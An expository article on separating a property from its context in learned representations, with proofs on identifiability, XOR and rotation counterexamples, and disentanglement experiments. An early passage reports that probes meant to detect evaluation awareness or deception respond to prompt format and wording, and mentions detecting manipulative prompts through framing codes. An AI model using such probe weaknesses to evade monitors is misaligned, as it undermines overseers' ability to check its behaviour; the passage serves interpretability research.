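# Separating a property from its context in learned representations, and when the separation can be identified

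## What does it mean to separate a property from its context?

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as sound waves, images or text, into lists of numbers that a computer can use more easily. Each list is a *representation*, or *code*, of the sample it came from. An *encoder* is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns a sample into a code. A *decoder* turns a code into a sample. Engineers often train the two together, adjusting both until the decoder's output matches the encoder's input, so the code has to hold the information the decoder needs to reproduce the sample.

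A single code for a whole sample is awkward when several unrelated things shaped the sample. A speech recording, for example, depends on both the speaker's voice and the words spoken. A speaker-recognition system needs only the voice, while a transcription system needs only the words. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, called such underlying causes factors of variation and argued that a good representation disentangles them. In the simplest case there are two factors, the *property* one wants to isolate and the *context*, which is everything else that varies in the sample. Bonyadi (2023), in *Autodecompose*, built such a system for speech. One encoder outputs a code for the voice, another outputs a code for everything else in the recording, including phonemes, emotion and rhythm, and a single decoder rebuilds the recording from both codes.

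Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally, runs into the same problem. Researchers often use probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A probe is little use if it responds to the setting in which the property usually appears rather than to the property itself. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test of the model or an ordinary request. A probe trained in the usual way, by contrasting exam-style benchmark questions with casual chat, labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were laid out like exam questions. After training on prompts in which layout and purpose varied separately, the figure fell to 7.2%. The study covered one language model and one kind of probe,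 and the improved probe had seen reformatted requests in training, but other work describes similar weaknesses. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list high-stakes vocabulary, villainous personas and role-play among the things that can set off a deception probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built detectors from 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. Two detectors from the same pair of wordings pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.9995, where 1 means identical), while two from different pairs agreed only loosely (0.37).

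### The model of a sample

Write a sample as

x = g(p, c),

where p is the value of the property, c is the value of the context, and g is the process that combines them. For speech, g covers everything from the speaker's throat to the microphone. Nobody observes p or c directly, and nobody has a formula for g. The two encoders and the decoder are then

z_P = E_P(x), z_C = E_C(x), x̂ = D(z_P, z_C),

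with z_P the property code, z_C the context code and x̂ the rebuilt sample. Capital letters (P, C, X, Z_P, Z_C) stand for the same quantities as random variables.

Achille and Soatto (2017) proved in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that for any discrete property p, there is a context variable c, independent of p, such that x = g(p, c). The equation is therefore a weak assumption when the property is discrete. The hard part is training two encoders to output the intended p and c.

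To illustrate the definitions, suppose there are only two voices and two words. Let P be 0 for voice A and 1 for voice B, and let C be 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Two separate tosses of a fair coin decide P and C. There are four possible recordings, all equally likely and different, so each recording corresponds to exactly one pair (p, c). The encoders receive only the recordings, not the values of P and C.

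### Measuring what a code holds

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits: H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the possible values of A. P and C each have two equally likely values, like a fair coin, so H(P) = H(C) = 1. The recording X has four equally likely values, so H(X) = 2. *Conditional entropy*, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. Once the voice is known, two equally likely words remain, so H(X|P) = 1.

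The *mutual information* between A and B is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B). The recording determines whose voice it is, so I(P;X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Knowing the word doesn't reduce uncertainty about the voice, so I(P;C) = 1 − 1 = 0. Two variables are *independent* exactly when their mutual information is zero.

*Conditional independence* is independence with a third variable held fixed. A and B are independent given K when I(A;B|K) = H(A|K) − H(A|B,K) is zero. Fixing a variable can remove a dependence or create one. If two codes each store a copy of P, they share one bit of information, but given P they share none, since neither has any uncertainty left. P and C are independent, but given whether the two bits are equal, each determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is one bit. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, burglaries and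 earthquakes are unrelated, but once the burglar alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

### Three demands on a split

A good property code should be *sufficient*, meaning that it holds all the information about the property that the sample holds, I(Z_P;P) = I(X;P). In the two-bit case, that is one bit. It should also be *invariant*, meaning that it does not change when only the context changes. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, write this as I(Z_P;C|P) = 0, which means that for anyone who knows the voice, the voice code adds no information about the words. They chose the conditional form because it still makes sense when property and context are correlated. Finally, the property and context codes together should hold enough information to rebuild the sample, H(X|Z_P,Z_C) = 0.

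No two of these demands guarantee the remaining one. The table gives the values in bits for four ways of coding the recordings.

| Property code | Context code | I(Z_P;P), should be 1 | I(Z_P;C given P), should be 0 | H(X given both codes), should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the whole recording | C | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| a constant | the whole recording | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| P | a constant | 1 | 0 | **1** |

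A property code that copies the whole recording is sufficient, and the decoder can use it, but the words have leaked into it. Achille and Soatto show that the leakage into a sufficient code is at most I(Z_P;X) − I(X;P), the information the code holds about the sample beyond what the property requires. Here that surplus is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and the whole bit leaks. Reducing the surplus to zero while keeping the code sufficient would eliminate the leakage.

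If the property code is a constant, invariance holds trivially and the context encoder has to carry all the information needed for reconstruction. This happens in practice. According to Bonyadi, the voice-conversion system AutoVC gives its encoder for the words a narrow output to reduce the risk that reconstruction bypasses the voice encoder.

The representation in the last row recognises speakers well but discards the words. Bengio and colleagues used this kind of loss to distinguish invariant features from disentangled ones. Both are insensitive to the context, but disentangling keeps the context information in the representation. They preferred to keep it because it is often hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need.

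The context code must meet the same requirements with the roles of p and c exchanged. If each code is sufficient for its own factor, the two codes together are enough to reconstruct x, because p and c together determine x. Reconstruction is still worth stating separately because it is the only requirement one can check without knowing p or c, by comparing x̂ with x.

Definitions of this separation differ in important ways. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, split the activations of language models into a code for the goal of a prompt and a code for its framing, or how the request is presented. Their sufficiency condition is I(A;v_A) = I(A;(v_A,v_B)), where A is one factor, v_A its code and v_B the other code. Two empty codes satisfy this equation because both sides are zero. Almudévar and Ortega proved that sufficiency also requires the two codes together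 to contain all the information the sample has about the factor. Farzam and colleagues get this from their reconstruction term and list it as a separate property, completeness.

They also relax invariance. Instead of requiring zero leakage, they limit the average squared inner product of the two codes, because they argue that not every goal goes with every framing in a fluent prompt. This constrains the angle between the codes but doesn't limit how much information they share. For example, the codes (b, 0) and (0, b) are orthogonal, but both contain b.

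### The same two factors under other names

Authors use many words for property and context, and "content" can refer to either. In speech research, "content" usually means the spoken words, which are the context when the voice is the property. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) uses "content" for the part of an image that stays the same when one crops or recolours it, and "style" for the part that may change, so content there corresponds to the property.

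| Work | Property | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Bonyadi | desired property (voice) | context property (including speech content) |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | content | style |
| Farzam and colleagues | goal | framing |
| Achille and Soatto | task variable | nuisance |
| Almudévar and Ortega | the factor a code is meant to describe | other factors and nuisances |

Which factor counts as the property depends on the use. Farzam and colleagues detect manipulative prompts by looking for anomalies in the framing code, so for their detector the framing is the property.

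### Identifiability

A pair of encoders and a decoder can fit the data perfectly and still produce the wrong codes, because other models with different codes may fit equally well. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) defines two models as observationally equivalent when they give the same probabilities to everything observable. A model is *identifiable* up to some set of changes if every observationally equivalent model in the allowed class differs from it only by those changes. This definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so an identifiability theorem rules out one source of error but not others, such as small samples and poor training.

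A definition of separation has to allow some changes to the code. For example, 1 − P is as good as P, because it sorts the recordings into the same two groups and a decoder trained alongside it undoes the flip. Achille and Soatto point out that, in general, any one-to-one relabelling of a code preserves sufficiency and invariance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues build this into their target, *block identification*, which requires the learned code to equal h(true factor) for some invertible function h. The code then contains all the information about the factor and none about anything else. This is a modest target, since h may be complicated enough that a simple classifier has difficulty recovering the factor from the code.

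For deterministic encoders, block identification of the property is equivalent to sufficiency plus invariance. Invariance means that the code depends only on p, so Z_P = h(P) for some function h. Sufficiency means that different values of p get different codes, so h is invertible.

An invertible relabelling of the pair (p, c) also loses no information, so the decoder can still rebuild every recording. But each of the two new codes may depend on both factors. For example, the property code could become P XOR C, which is 1 when the two bits differ and so gives one speaker a different label for each word. To keep the factors separate, each code therefore needs its own invertible map. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) states its result this way, with one map for content and another for style. The weaker blockwise definition in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional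 Representation Learning* (2026) also lets the blocks swap, so one would still have to find out which code holds the voice.

A method can learn the same codes on every training run and still fail to separate a property from its context. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish statistical identifiability, where repeated training runs produce the same codes up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, where the codes match the factors that generated the data. A method that returned the same mixture of voice and words on every run would have statistical but not structural identifiability.

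Identifiability depends on the available observations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will. In their language-model example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available text, even a method with a valid identifiability guarantee recovers only the combination.

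## Why can unlabelled observations not settle the separation?

Someone who has only unlabelled recordings can check whether the decoder can rebuild each recording from a pair of codes, and whether the two codes are independent of each other. When voice and words vary independently, the true pair of codes passes both checks, but so do other pairs, including some in which the voice code holds no information about the voice.

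### Two fair bits

In the example with two voices and two words, let Q = P XOR C.

| Recording | P | C | Q = P XOR C |
|---|---|---|---|
| voice A, "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| voice A, "no" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| voice B, "yes" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| voice B, "no" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Q is a fair bit independent of C. When C = 0, Q = P, and when C = 1, Q = 1 − P. P is a fair bit independent of C, so in both cases Q is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.

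The codes Q and C also determine the recording, because Q XOR C = P. Define a second generating process

g′(q, c) = g(q XOR c, c).

Then g′(Q, C) = g(P, C) = X. Two independent fair coins produce the same four recordings, equally often, through either g or g′. Encoders that output Q and C have zero reconstruction error and independent outputs (I(Q;C) = 0), as do encoders that output P and C. But I(Q;P) is also 0, by the same argument with P and C exchanged, so Q, the supposed voice code, carries no information about the voice on its own.

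A model with two independent fair bits can match the four recordings to the four possible bit pairs in 4! = 24 ways, all of which fit perfectly. In four of these, the first bit is P and the second is C, up to flipped labels. In another four, the order is reversed. In the remaining 16, one of the bits is P XOR C.

A person would reject Q immediately because "voice A saying yes or voice B saying no" is an odd category. That judgement relies on knowing about speakers, or on noticing that two recordings of one voice sound alike, and neither is possible from only how often each of the four recordings occurs.

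The proof requires P to be exactly fair. Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, studied such mixtures for variables that take finitely many values and whose addition wraps around, so that adding two bits means taking their XOR. He proved that for independent, non-constant bits u and v, the bits v and u XOR v are independent if and only if u is fair. Suppose voice B speaks in 10% of the recordings and the word is "no" in 20%. Then Q is 1 in 10% of the "yes" recordings and in 90% of the "no" recordings, so an independence test rejects the pair (Q, C). Only the original pair (P, C) passes, though the test doesn't show which of its two codes is the voice. If the voices are equally common and only the words are unbalanced, the test identifies the context code but can't determine whether P or Q is the property code.

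Yeredor's result also explains why bias helps. Mixing biased bits makes them more random. In the 10% and 20% example, P has 0.47 bits of entropy, C has 0.72 and Q has 0.83, so a search for the combinations with the lowest entropy finds P and C. With fair bits, all three have exactly one bit of entropy, and the search cannot tell them apart. Small biases help only a little. If both bits equal 1 with probability 0.49, Q and C share about 0.0003 bits of information, and detecting that takes on the order of ten thousand recordings.

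### Rotated Gaussians

The same thing happens with continuous factors. Let P and C now be independent standard Gaussians, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. P might be the pitch of the voice and C the speed of speech, both suitably rescaled. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

U = (P − C)/√2, V = (P + C)/√2.

The joint density of P and C is

(1/2π) exp(−(p² + c²)/2),

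which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, since u² + v² = p² + c², and it doesn't stretch or shrink areas. The density of (U, V) is therefore

(1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2),

which is the product of two standard Gaussian densities. U and V are again independent standard Gaussians.

The rotated codes U and V each mix pitch and speed equally. The covariance of V with P is E[(P + C)P]/√2 = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is also the correlation because every variance is 1. V has the same correlation with C, while U has a correlation of 0.71 with P and −0.71 with C. Squaring 0.71 gives one half, so each rotated code accounts for half of the variance in pitch and half of the variance in speed. A decoder that first rotates the codes back still rebuilds every recording.

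Any other angle fits the data equally well, so there are infinitely many alternative separations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, show more generally that rotating independent standard Gaussians in any number of dimensions leaves their joint density unchanged. They also reach this conclusion by counting parameters. A Gaussian distribution is completely determined by its mean and covariances. In two dimensions there are two variances and one covariance, but a linear mixture of two factors has four coefficients, so the data leave one number, the angle, undetermined.

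This proof requires bell curves (Gaussian distributions), just as the XOR proof requires fairness. If P and C are uniform between −1 and 1, the pairs (p, c) fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, where an extreme value of U forces V to be close to 0, so the rotated codes are dependent. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this. It assumes that observations are linear mixtures of independent factors and looks for the least Gaussian linear combinations, since sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than their parts. It recovers the factors, up to order and scale, if at most one is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the theorem to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and to Comon in 1994, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) keeps independence and non-Gaussianity among its assumptions.

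So a fair bit plays roughly the same role under XOR as a Gaussian factor does under rotation, although ICA tolerates one Gaussian factor and Yeredor's condition allows no fair bits. The linear theorem is of limited use for speech or images, however, because the process g that turns a voice and a sentence into sound is far from linear.

### Independent codes exist for any data

Without linearity, non-Gaussian factors no longer help identify the separation. Darmois published the key construction in 1952, and *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) generalised it. For two observed variables X₁ and X₂ with a joint density, the construction works as follows.

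1. Replace x₁ by its rank in the population, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). This rank is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ by its rank among samples with the same x₁, that is, y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). Within each such group, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. Its distribution is the same in every group, so y₂ is independent of x₁ and of y₁.
3. If there are more variables, rank each one among samples that agree on all the earlier variables.

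A growth chart can turn children's age (X₁) and height (X₂) into two independent codes. The first is age, and the second is the child's height percentile for that age, which is independent of age by construction. Together they give back the height. One can also start with height and rank each child's age among children of the same height, which produces another pair of independent codes from which both measurements can be recovered. The two pairs are incompatible, and neither has to match the factors that shaped the children's growth, such as genes and nutrition.

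There are many more solutions. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) reviews the 1999 argument and lists several ways to generate them. One can apply a linear transformation to the data before constructing the codes. One can also take the finished codes, which fill the unit square evenly, and apply any invertible map of the square that preserves areas. For example, one can keep y₁ and replace y₂ by y₁ + y₂, subtracting 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The new y₂ is uniform and independent of y₁ for the same reason that P XOR C is independent of C, since XOR is also addition that wraps around, at 2 instead of 1.

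Hyvärinen and Pajunen concluded that infinitely many solutions always exist unless one limits the set of mixing functions. Knowing the true distribution of each factor doesn't change this. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, one can stretch each uniform code to match the true factor's distribution, or any other, without recovering the factor. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the factors. In a sound recording, the air pressure at a single instant would qualify as the "voice". *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that finding independent components and finding the original sources are the same task for linear mixtures that meet the ICA conditions, but not for nonlinear ones.

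### The impossibility theorem of 2019

By the late 2010s, many researchers were training neural networks to *disentangle* images without labels, that is, to learn a code in which each coordinate follows one factor, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a theorem about this approach in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018).

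Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be a list of d > 1 factors with any distribution that has a density and makes the factors independent, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- ∂f_i/∂u_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point u. In other words, changing any single original factor changes every one of the new factors.

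The proof reduces every case to the rotated Gaussian. Convert each factor to its rank, which is uniform. Convert each rank to a standard Gaussian value. Multiply the resulting vector by a rotation-like (orthogonal) matrix A that has no zero entries, which gives independent standard Gaussians again, each of them a mixture of all the old ones. Then undo the first two conversions, so that each coordinate returns to its original distribution. With F for the conversion to ranks and Φ for the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, both applied coordinate by coordinate, this is

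f(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(A Φ⁻¹(F(z)))).

In two dimensions A can be the 45-degree rotation. For more dimensions Locatello and colleagues construct an infinite family of suitable matrices.

Suppose a process generates samples from z. A second process can start from f(z), apply the inverse of f, and then run the original process, which generates the same samples with the same probabilities. A learning method that receives only samples therefore gets the same input from both processes. If its code separates the factors in z, it mixes those in f(z), so it is wrong about at least one of the two processes. The argument also applies when the property and the context each consist of several coordinates, because every coordinate of f(z) depends on all coordinates of z, and hence on both the property and the context.

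For every process with independent factors, there is a rival process that the same method would get wrong. The method could still succeed every time if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the world. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires *inductive biases*, assumptions that make some solutions more likely than others, both in the method and in the data. The method's biases must pick out one solution, and the data must be such that this solution is the true one.

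The theorem also covers only independent factors, although its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. It requires a density, so it doesn't apply to discrete factors and doesn't conflict with Yeredor's proof that biased bits are identifiable.

### Why more data or a larger network does not help

The proofs share one pattern: two models, one set of probabilities for the observations. They differ in what they assume.

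| Rival codes | Assumption about the factors | Generating processes needed | What would exclude the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| P XOR C in place of P | independent, P exactly fair | any relabelling of the four recordings | a biased P |
| rotated Gaussians | independent, both Gaussian | linear ones are enough | a linear process with at most one Gaussian factor |
| ranks within groups (1999) | none, but the data have a density | unrestricted invertible functions | a narrower set of processes, or richer observations |
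| the function f (2019) | independent, with a density | unrestricted invertible functions | a narrower set of processes, or richer observations |

More data gives a more accurate estimate of how often each sample occurs, but g and g′ predict exactly the same frequencies, so more data cannot favour either one. Suppose someone initially thinks that g and g′ are equally plausible. Each model gives every recording probability 1/4, so N recordings have probability (1/4)^N under both, and the odds stay even however large N is. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes the same point by comparison with supervised learning, where even simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers converge to the right answer as the data grow without limit.

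A better optimiser does not help if the training objective consists of reconstruction error and a penalty for dependence between the codes, because the correct codes and the rival codes both reach its minimum of zero. The optimiser will reach one or the other for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as its starting point. A larger network can make the problem worse, because it can represent more generating processes, including rivals that a smaller network could not.

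Practical objectives often contain more than these two terms, and a network's architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others. Both can lead training to favour one solution among those that the two terms rate equally. Whether that solution recovers the true factors is an empirical question.

### What 12,600 trained models showed

Locatello and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They compared six methods, all variants of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). The encoder in a VAE maps each sample to a Gaussian distribution over possible codes, and training pulls these distributions towards a fixed one, usually with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that this choice brings back the rotation problem. The six methods add different penalties meant to encourage disentanglement, mostly by making the coordinates of the code independent.

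The team trained each method at six penalty strengths, from 50 random starting points (seeds), on each of seven image data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. The images were simple, such as small shapes that vary in position and size or cars seen from different angles, so the true factors were known and could be used for scoring. All models had the same architecture and a ten-dimensional code. The team then used six published metrics to measure how well each code separated the factors.

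On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Runs with a poor setting often scored higher than runs with a good one because they had a better seed. This is expected if several splits fit equally well, but training runs that got stuck at poor solutions could produce the same pattern.

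The team tested whether four scores that need no labels could identify the good models: reconstruction error, the distance between the codes and the fixed Gaussian distribution, the overall training objective, and the estimated dependence between coordinates. Some of them correlated with the disentanglement metrics in places, but not consistently. The team also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on data with labels, then retraining with a new seed. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model, where about 50% would be chance.

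| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Labels on one data set help with that data set but are of little use on others, and even with a good setting, the result still depends on the random seed.

Stronger independence penalties generally reduced the dependence between coordinates of codes sampled from the clouds. Unexpectedly, in every method except DIP-VAE-I, they generally increased the dependence between coordinates of the clouds' centres, which people normally use as the codes.

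These results come from small, mostly synthetic images and penalty strengths the team fixed in advance, so other settings might have done better. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven metrics and reached the same conclusions.

### What researchers did next

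In reply, *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposed choosing a model by how closely its code agrees with the codes of other models trained with the same settings but different seeds. The method assumes that successful runs resemble each other, up to the order and sign of the coordinates, while each failed run mixes the factors in its own way. Across 5,400 models, this ranking worked about as well as the metrics that need labels. The result doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues, whose label-free scores each used one model at a time.

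Ranking models by agreement between runs relies on a bias of VAEs. Duan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that implementation choices in VAEs push the decoder towards a form in which different coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the image they affect. Successful runs converge on the true factors if those factors behave this way. Otherwise, the runs may agree on the wrong split and still be ranked highly. In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, agreement between runs is evidence of statistical identifiability but not of structural identifiability. Duan and colleagues also argue that there is no single correct answer. Colour, for instance, can be split into hue and saturation or into amounts of red, green and blue, and metrics that accept only one of these penalise a model for learning the other.

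The same limits apply to finding concepts inside an already trained network. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) covers the common case in which concepts are directions in the network's internal representation. It shows that principal component analysis, which looks for uncorrelated perpendicular directions, is guaranteed to find the true concepts if they are uncorrelated, lie along perpendicular directions and have unequal variances. The rotated Gaussians fail the last condition. ICA doesn't need perpendicular directions, but it needs fully independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian. These conditions are hard to meet in practice, since many generative models use Gaussian representations and real concepts often occur together. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern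 because most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its data had dark backgrounds.

Most later theory changes one of the assumptions in the table of rivals. Some researchers narrow the set of generating processes. For example, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires each factor to change the sample in a direction perpendicular to the others. Other researchers collect more than isolated samples, such as time series or an additional observed variable. Gresele and colleagues use two different views of the same factors.

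## Can assumptions about the data-generating process replace supervision?

Each rival split in the previous section requires its own generating process, such as g′ for P XOR C. Restricting the allowed processes can therefore exclude rival splits without labels, if the true process meets the restriction and the rival processes do not.

Several recent restrictions concern derivatives. Suppose that the pitch of the voice, p, and the speed of speech, c, vary smoothly. The partial derivative ∂g/∂p is a list of how fast each coordinate of the sample changes when only the pitch changes, and ∂g/∂c is the same for speed. The two lists are the columns of a matrix, the *Jacobian* of g. Excited speakers may talk both higher and faster, which makes pitch and speed correlated in the data. This correlation doesn't affect the columns, because they describe what a change in pitch or speed does to a recording,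 however often that change occurs.

The rotated Gaussians are a good test for such restrictions. In the simplest version, the sample is x = (p, c), and the Jacobian columns for p and c are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In terms of the rotated codes U and V, the same sample is ((v + u)/√2, (v − u)/√2), so the columns for u and v are (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2.

### Perpendicular effects

Simon and colleagues define factors as quantities that move the sample in perpendicular directions, which they call functional orthogonality. For any two factors z_i and z_j, at every point,

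(∂g/∂z_i)ᵀ (∂g/∂z_j) = 0.

Equivalently, the Jacobian is a product QD. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that give the direction of each factor's effect, and the diagonal entries of D give its strength.

Their assumption also constrains any two allowed processes that generate the same samples. Let R be the matrix that rotates the directions of one process into those of the other. If R stays constant to every order when each factor varies alone, it must also stay constant when several vary together. They argue that an effect that appears only when factors vary together would belong to no single factor.

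The rotated Gaussians pass both parts. The inner product of the rotated columns is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and R is the same 45-degree rotation everywhere. What excludes them is an assumption about the factors' distribution, which takes one of two forms:

- The factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, as in linear ICA.
- The factors may be dependent, but their range is bounded and every combination of values can occur, so that the possible values fill a box once each factor is suitably rescaled.

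Simon and colleagues prove that either assumption makes the factors identifiable up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each. The result doesn't contradict the 2019 impossibility theorem, because that theorem allows any invertible process.

The proof for the box compares the true process with a rival that also meets the assumptions. Let h map the rival's factors to the true ones. Since both Jacobians have the form QD, the Jacobian of h is a diagonal matrix times R times another diagonal matrix. After rescaling, h maps the box smoothly onto itself, so it takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. On a face, one true factor stays at its extreme, so one row and one column of R must be zero except for a single 1 or −1. On an edge, all factors but one are at an extreme, so R can only reorder the factors and flip signs. Since R is continuous, it is constant along each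 edge. Edges in every direction meet at a corner, so R stays constant when any one factor varies alone from there. The further clause then makes all derivatives of R zero at the corner. Because the theorem assumes functions that equal their Taylor series, R is the same reordering everywhere, and each rival factor depends on one true factor.

The proof relies on the extremes of the data. If both Gaussians are cut off at three standard deviations, the theorem applies. A rival model with its box rotated by 45 degrees then gives zero probability only to samples near the corners of the true box, about 0.35% of the data. The two densities agree everywhere else inside the true box.

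What counts as a factor can also depend on the range of the data. In one of Simon and colleagues' examples, a ball's position on a field can be coded by its x and y coordinates or by distance and angle, and both codes have perpendicular derivatives. On a rectangular field, only x and y can take all combinations of their values, while on a field shaped like a slice of a ring, only distance and angle can.

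To test the theory, the team trained 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that model a probability density, on synthetic data with 3, 6 or 9 factors, independent in some runs and dependent in others. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those trained with a penalty for non-perpendicular derivatives often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were dependent, while those trained without it consistently failed to recover them. However, the data were constructed to meet the assumption, and the penalty enforced only the perpendicular derivatives, not the further clause.

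In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues removed the bias towards perpendicular effects from variational autoencoders by replacing the usual Gaussian codes with more flexible ones, keeping the rest of the objective. On images of simple 3D scenes, a common disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from an average of 0.53 to 0.18 over ten seeds. On small 2D shapes it fell from 0.19 to 0.10. The bias clearly matters, but even with it the score was low on the 2D shapes and varied widely between seeds on the 3D scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

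### Effects on different parts of the sample

Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also conclude that perpendicular derivatives are not enough by themselves. Without assumptions about the factors' distribution, even a process that preserves all small distances leaves the factors undetermined up to an affine map, meaning a linear mixture plus a shift. They therefore look for conditions on g that work for almost any distribution. The strictest, Type D, is

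(∂g_n/∂p)(∂g_n/∂c) = 0 for every coordinate n of the sample,

so no coordinate responds to both factors. In an image of two objects, each object would control its own pixels.

This condition excludes the rotated Gaussians. Multiplying the rotated columns entry by entry gives (1/2, −1/2). These entries sum to zero, so the columns' inner product is zero, but Type D requires each entry to be zero.

The proof is short for two one-dimensional factors. Let a and b be the columns of the true decoder's Jacobian. Type D means that a and b are never non-zero in the same coordinate. By the chain rule, a rival decoder that reproduces the same samples has columns αa + βb and γa + δb, whose entry-by-entry product is αγa² + βδb². If the rival is also Type D, this product is zero, so αγ = 0 and βδ = 0. The rival's codes are an invertible function of the true factors, so αδ ≠ βγ. Therefore either β = γ =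 0 or α = δ = 0, and each rival code depends on only one true factor.

Factors with several dimensions must also be *irreducible*, meaning that a true factor can't be split into smaller parts that are independent in the same sense. Otherwise, a rival model could regroup the parts. The theorem then identifies each factor up to an invertible relabelling, if the learned model has the same number of factors. The factors can be strongly correlated, as computers and desks are in the slides for *Mechanistic Independence for Identifiable Disentanglement*. But every small change of one factor must be possible, and the set of possible values must have no holes.

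Type D is too strict for most images, so Matthes and colleagues prove similar theorems under weaker conditions. They also describe where each one fails when the factors are objects in a picture.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type D | no coordinate responds to two factors | shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| Type M | the coordinates that respond to one factor never include all those that respond to another | an object visible only through its reflection |
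| Type S | the Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries only when its columns follow the true factors | possible failure when one-dimensional factors share more than half of the pixels they affect |
| Type H₂ | ∂²g/∂p∂c = 0, so g is a function of p plus a function of c | most shadows, reflections and occlusion; transparency unless colours add exactly |

In the test case, Types M and S also exclude the rotation, because it turns a Jacobian with two non-zero entries into one with four. Type H₂ does not exclude it, because every second derivative of a linear map is zero both before and after the rotation. Type H₂ therefore helps only when the process is curved along each factor.

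These conditions suit scenes made of separate objects better than speech. A speaker's voice and words both affect nearly every moment of a recording, so a waveform would violate Type D and probably Type M.

Training is also difficult because, according to Matthes and colleagues, the Type S condition is intractable to optimise. They tested a substitute penalty, the sum of |∂g_n/∂p| · |∂g_n/∂c| over all coordinates, on synthetic data with two, three or five factors. The penalty worked when the factors affected mostly different coordinates, but as the overlap grew, more training runs ended in poor solutions.

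### Domains with the same property and different contexts

Unlabelled samples often come from several known sources, or *domains*. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* uses domains that share the same distribution of the property (content) but differ in their distribution of the context (style). In one of its data sets, the domains are cats, dogs and wild animals, the property is pose, and the context is breed. The method does not require cats and dogs to be matched by pose.

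The condition on g is

(∂g/∂p)ᵀ (∂g/∂c) = 0,

where p and c can now each have many dimensions. Changes of pose and changes of breed move the image in perpendicular directions, but the dimensions within a pose can interact freely. The theorem has two parts. If the domains differ enough in their contexts, any model that matches the distribution of every domain learns a property code that depends only on p. If the derivatives of both the true process and the learned one are also perpendicular, the context code depends only on c.

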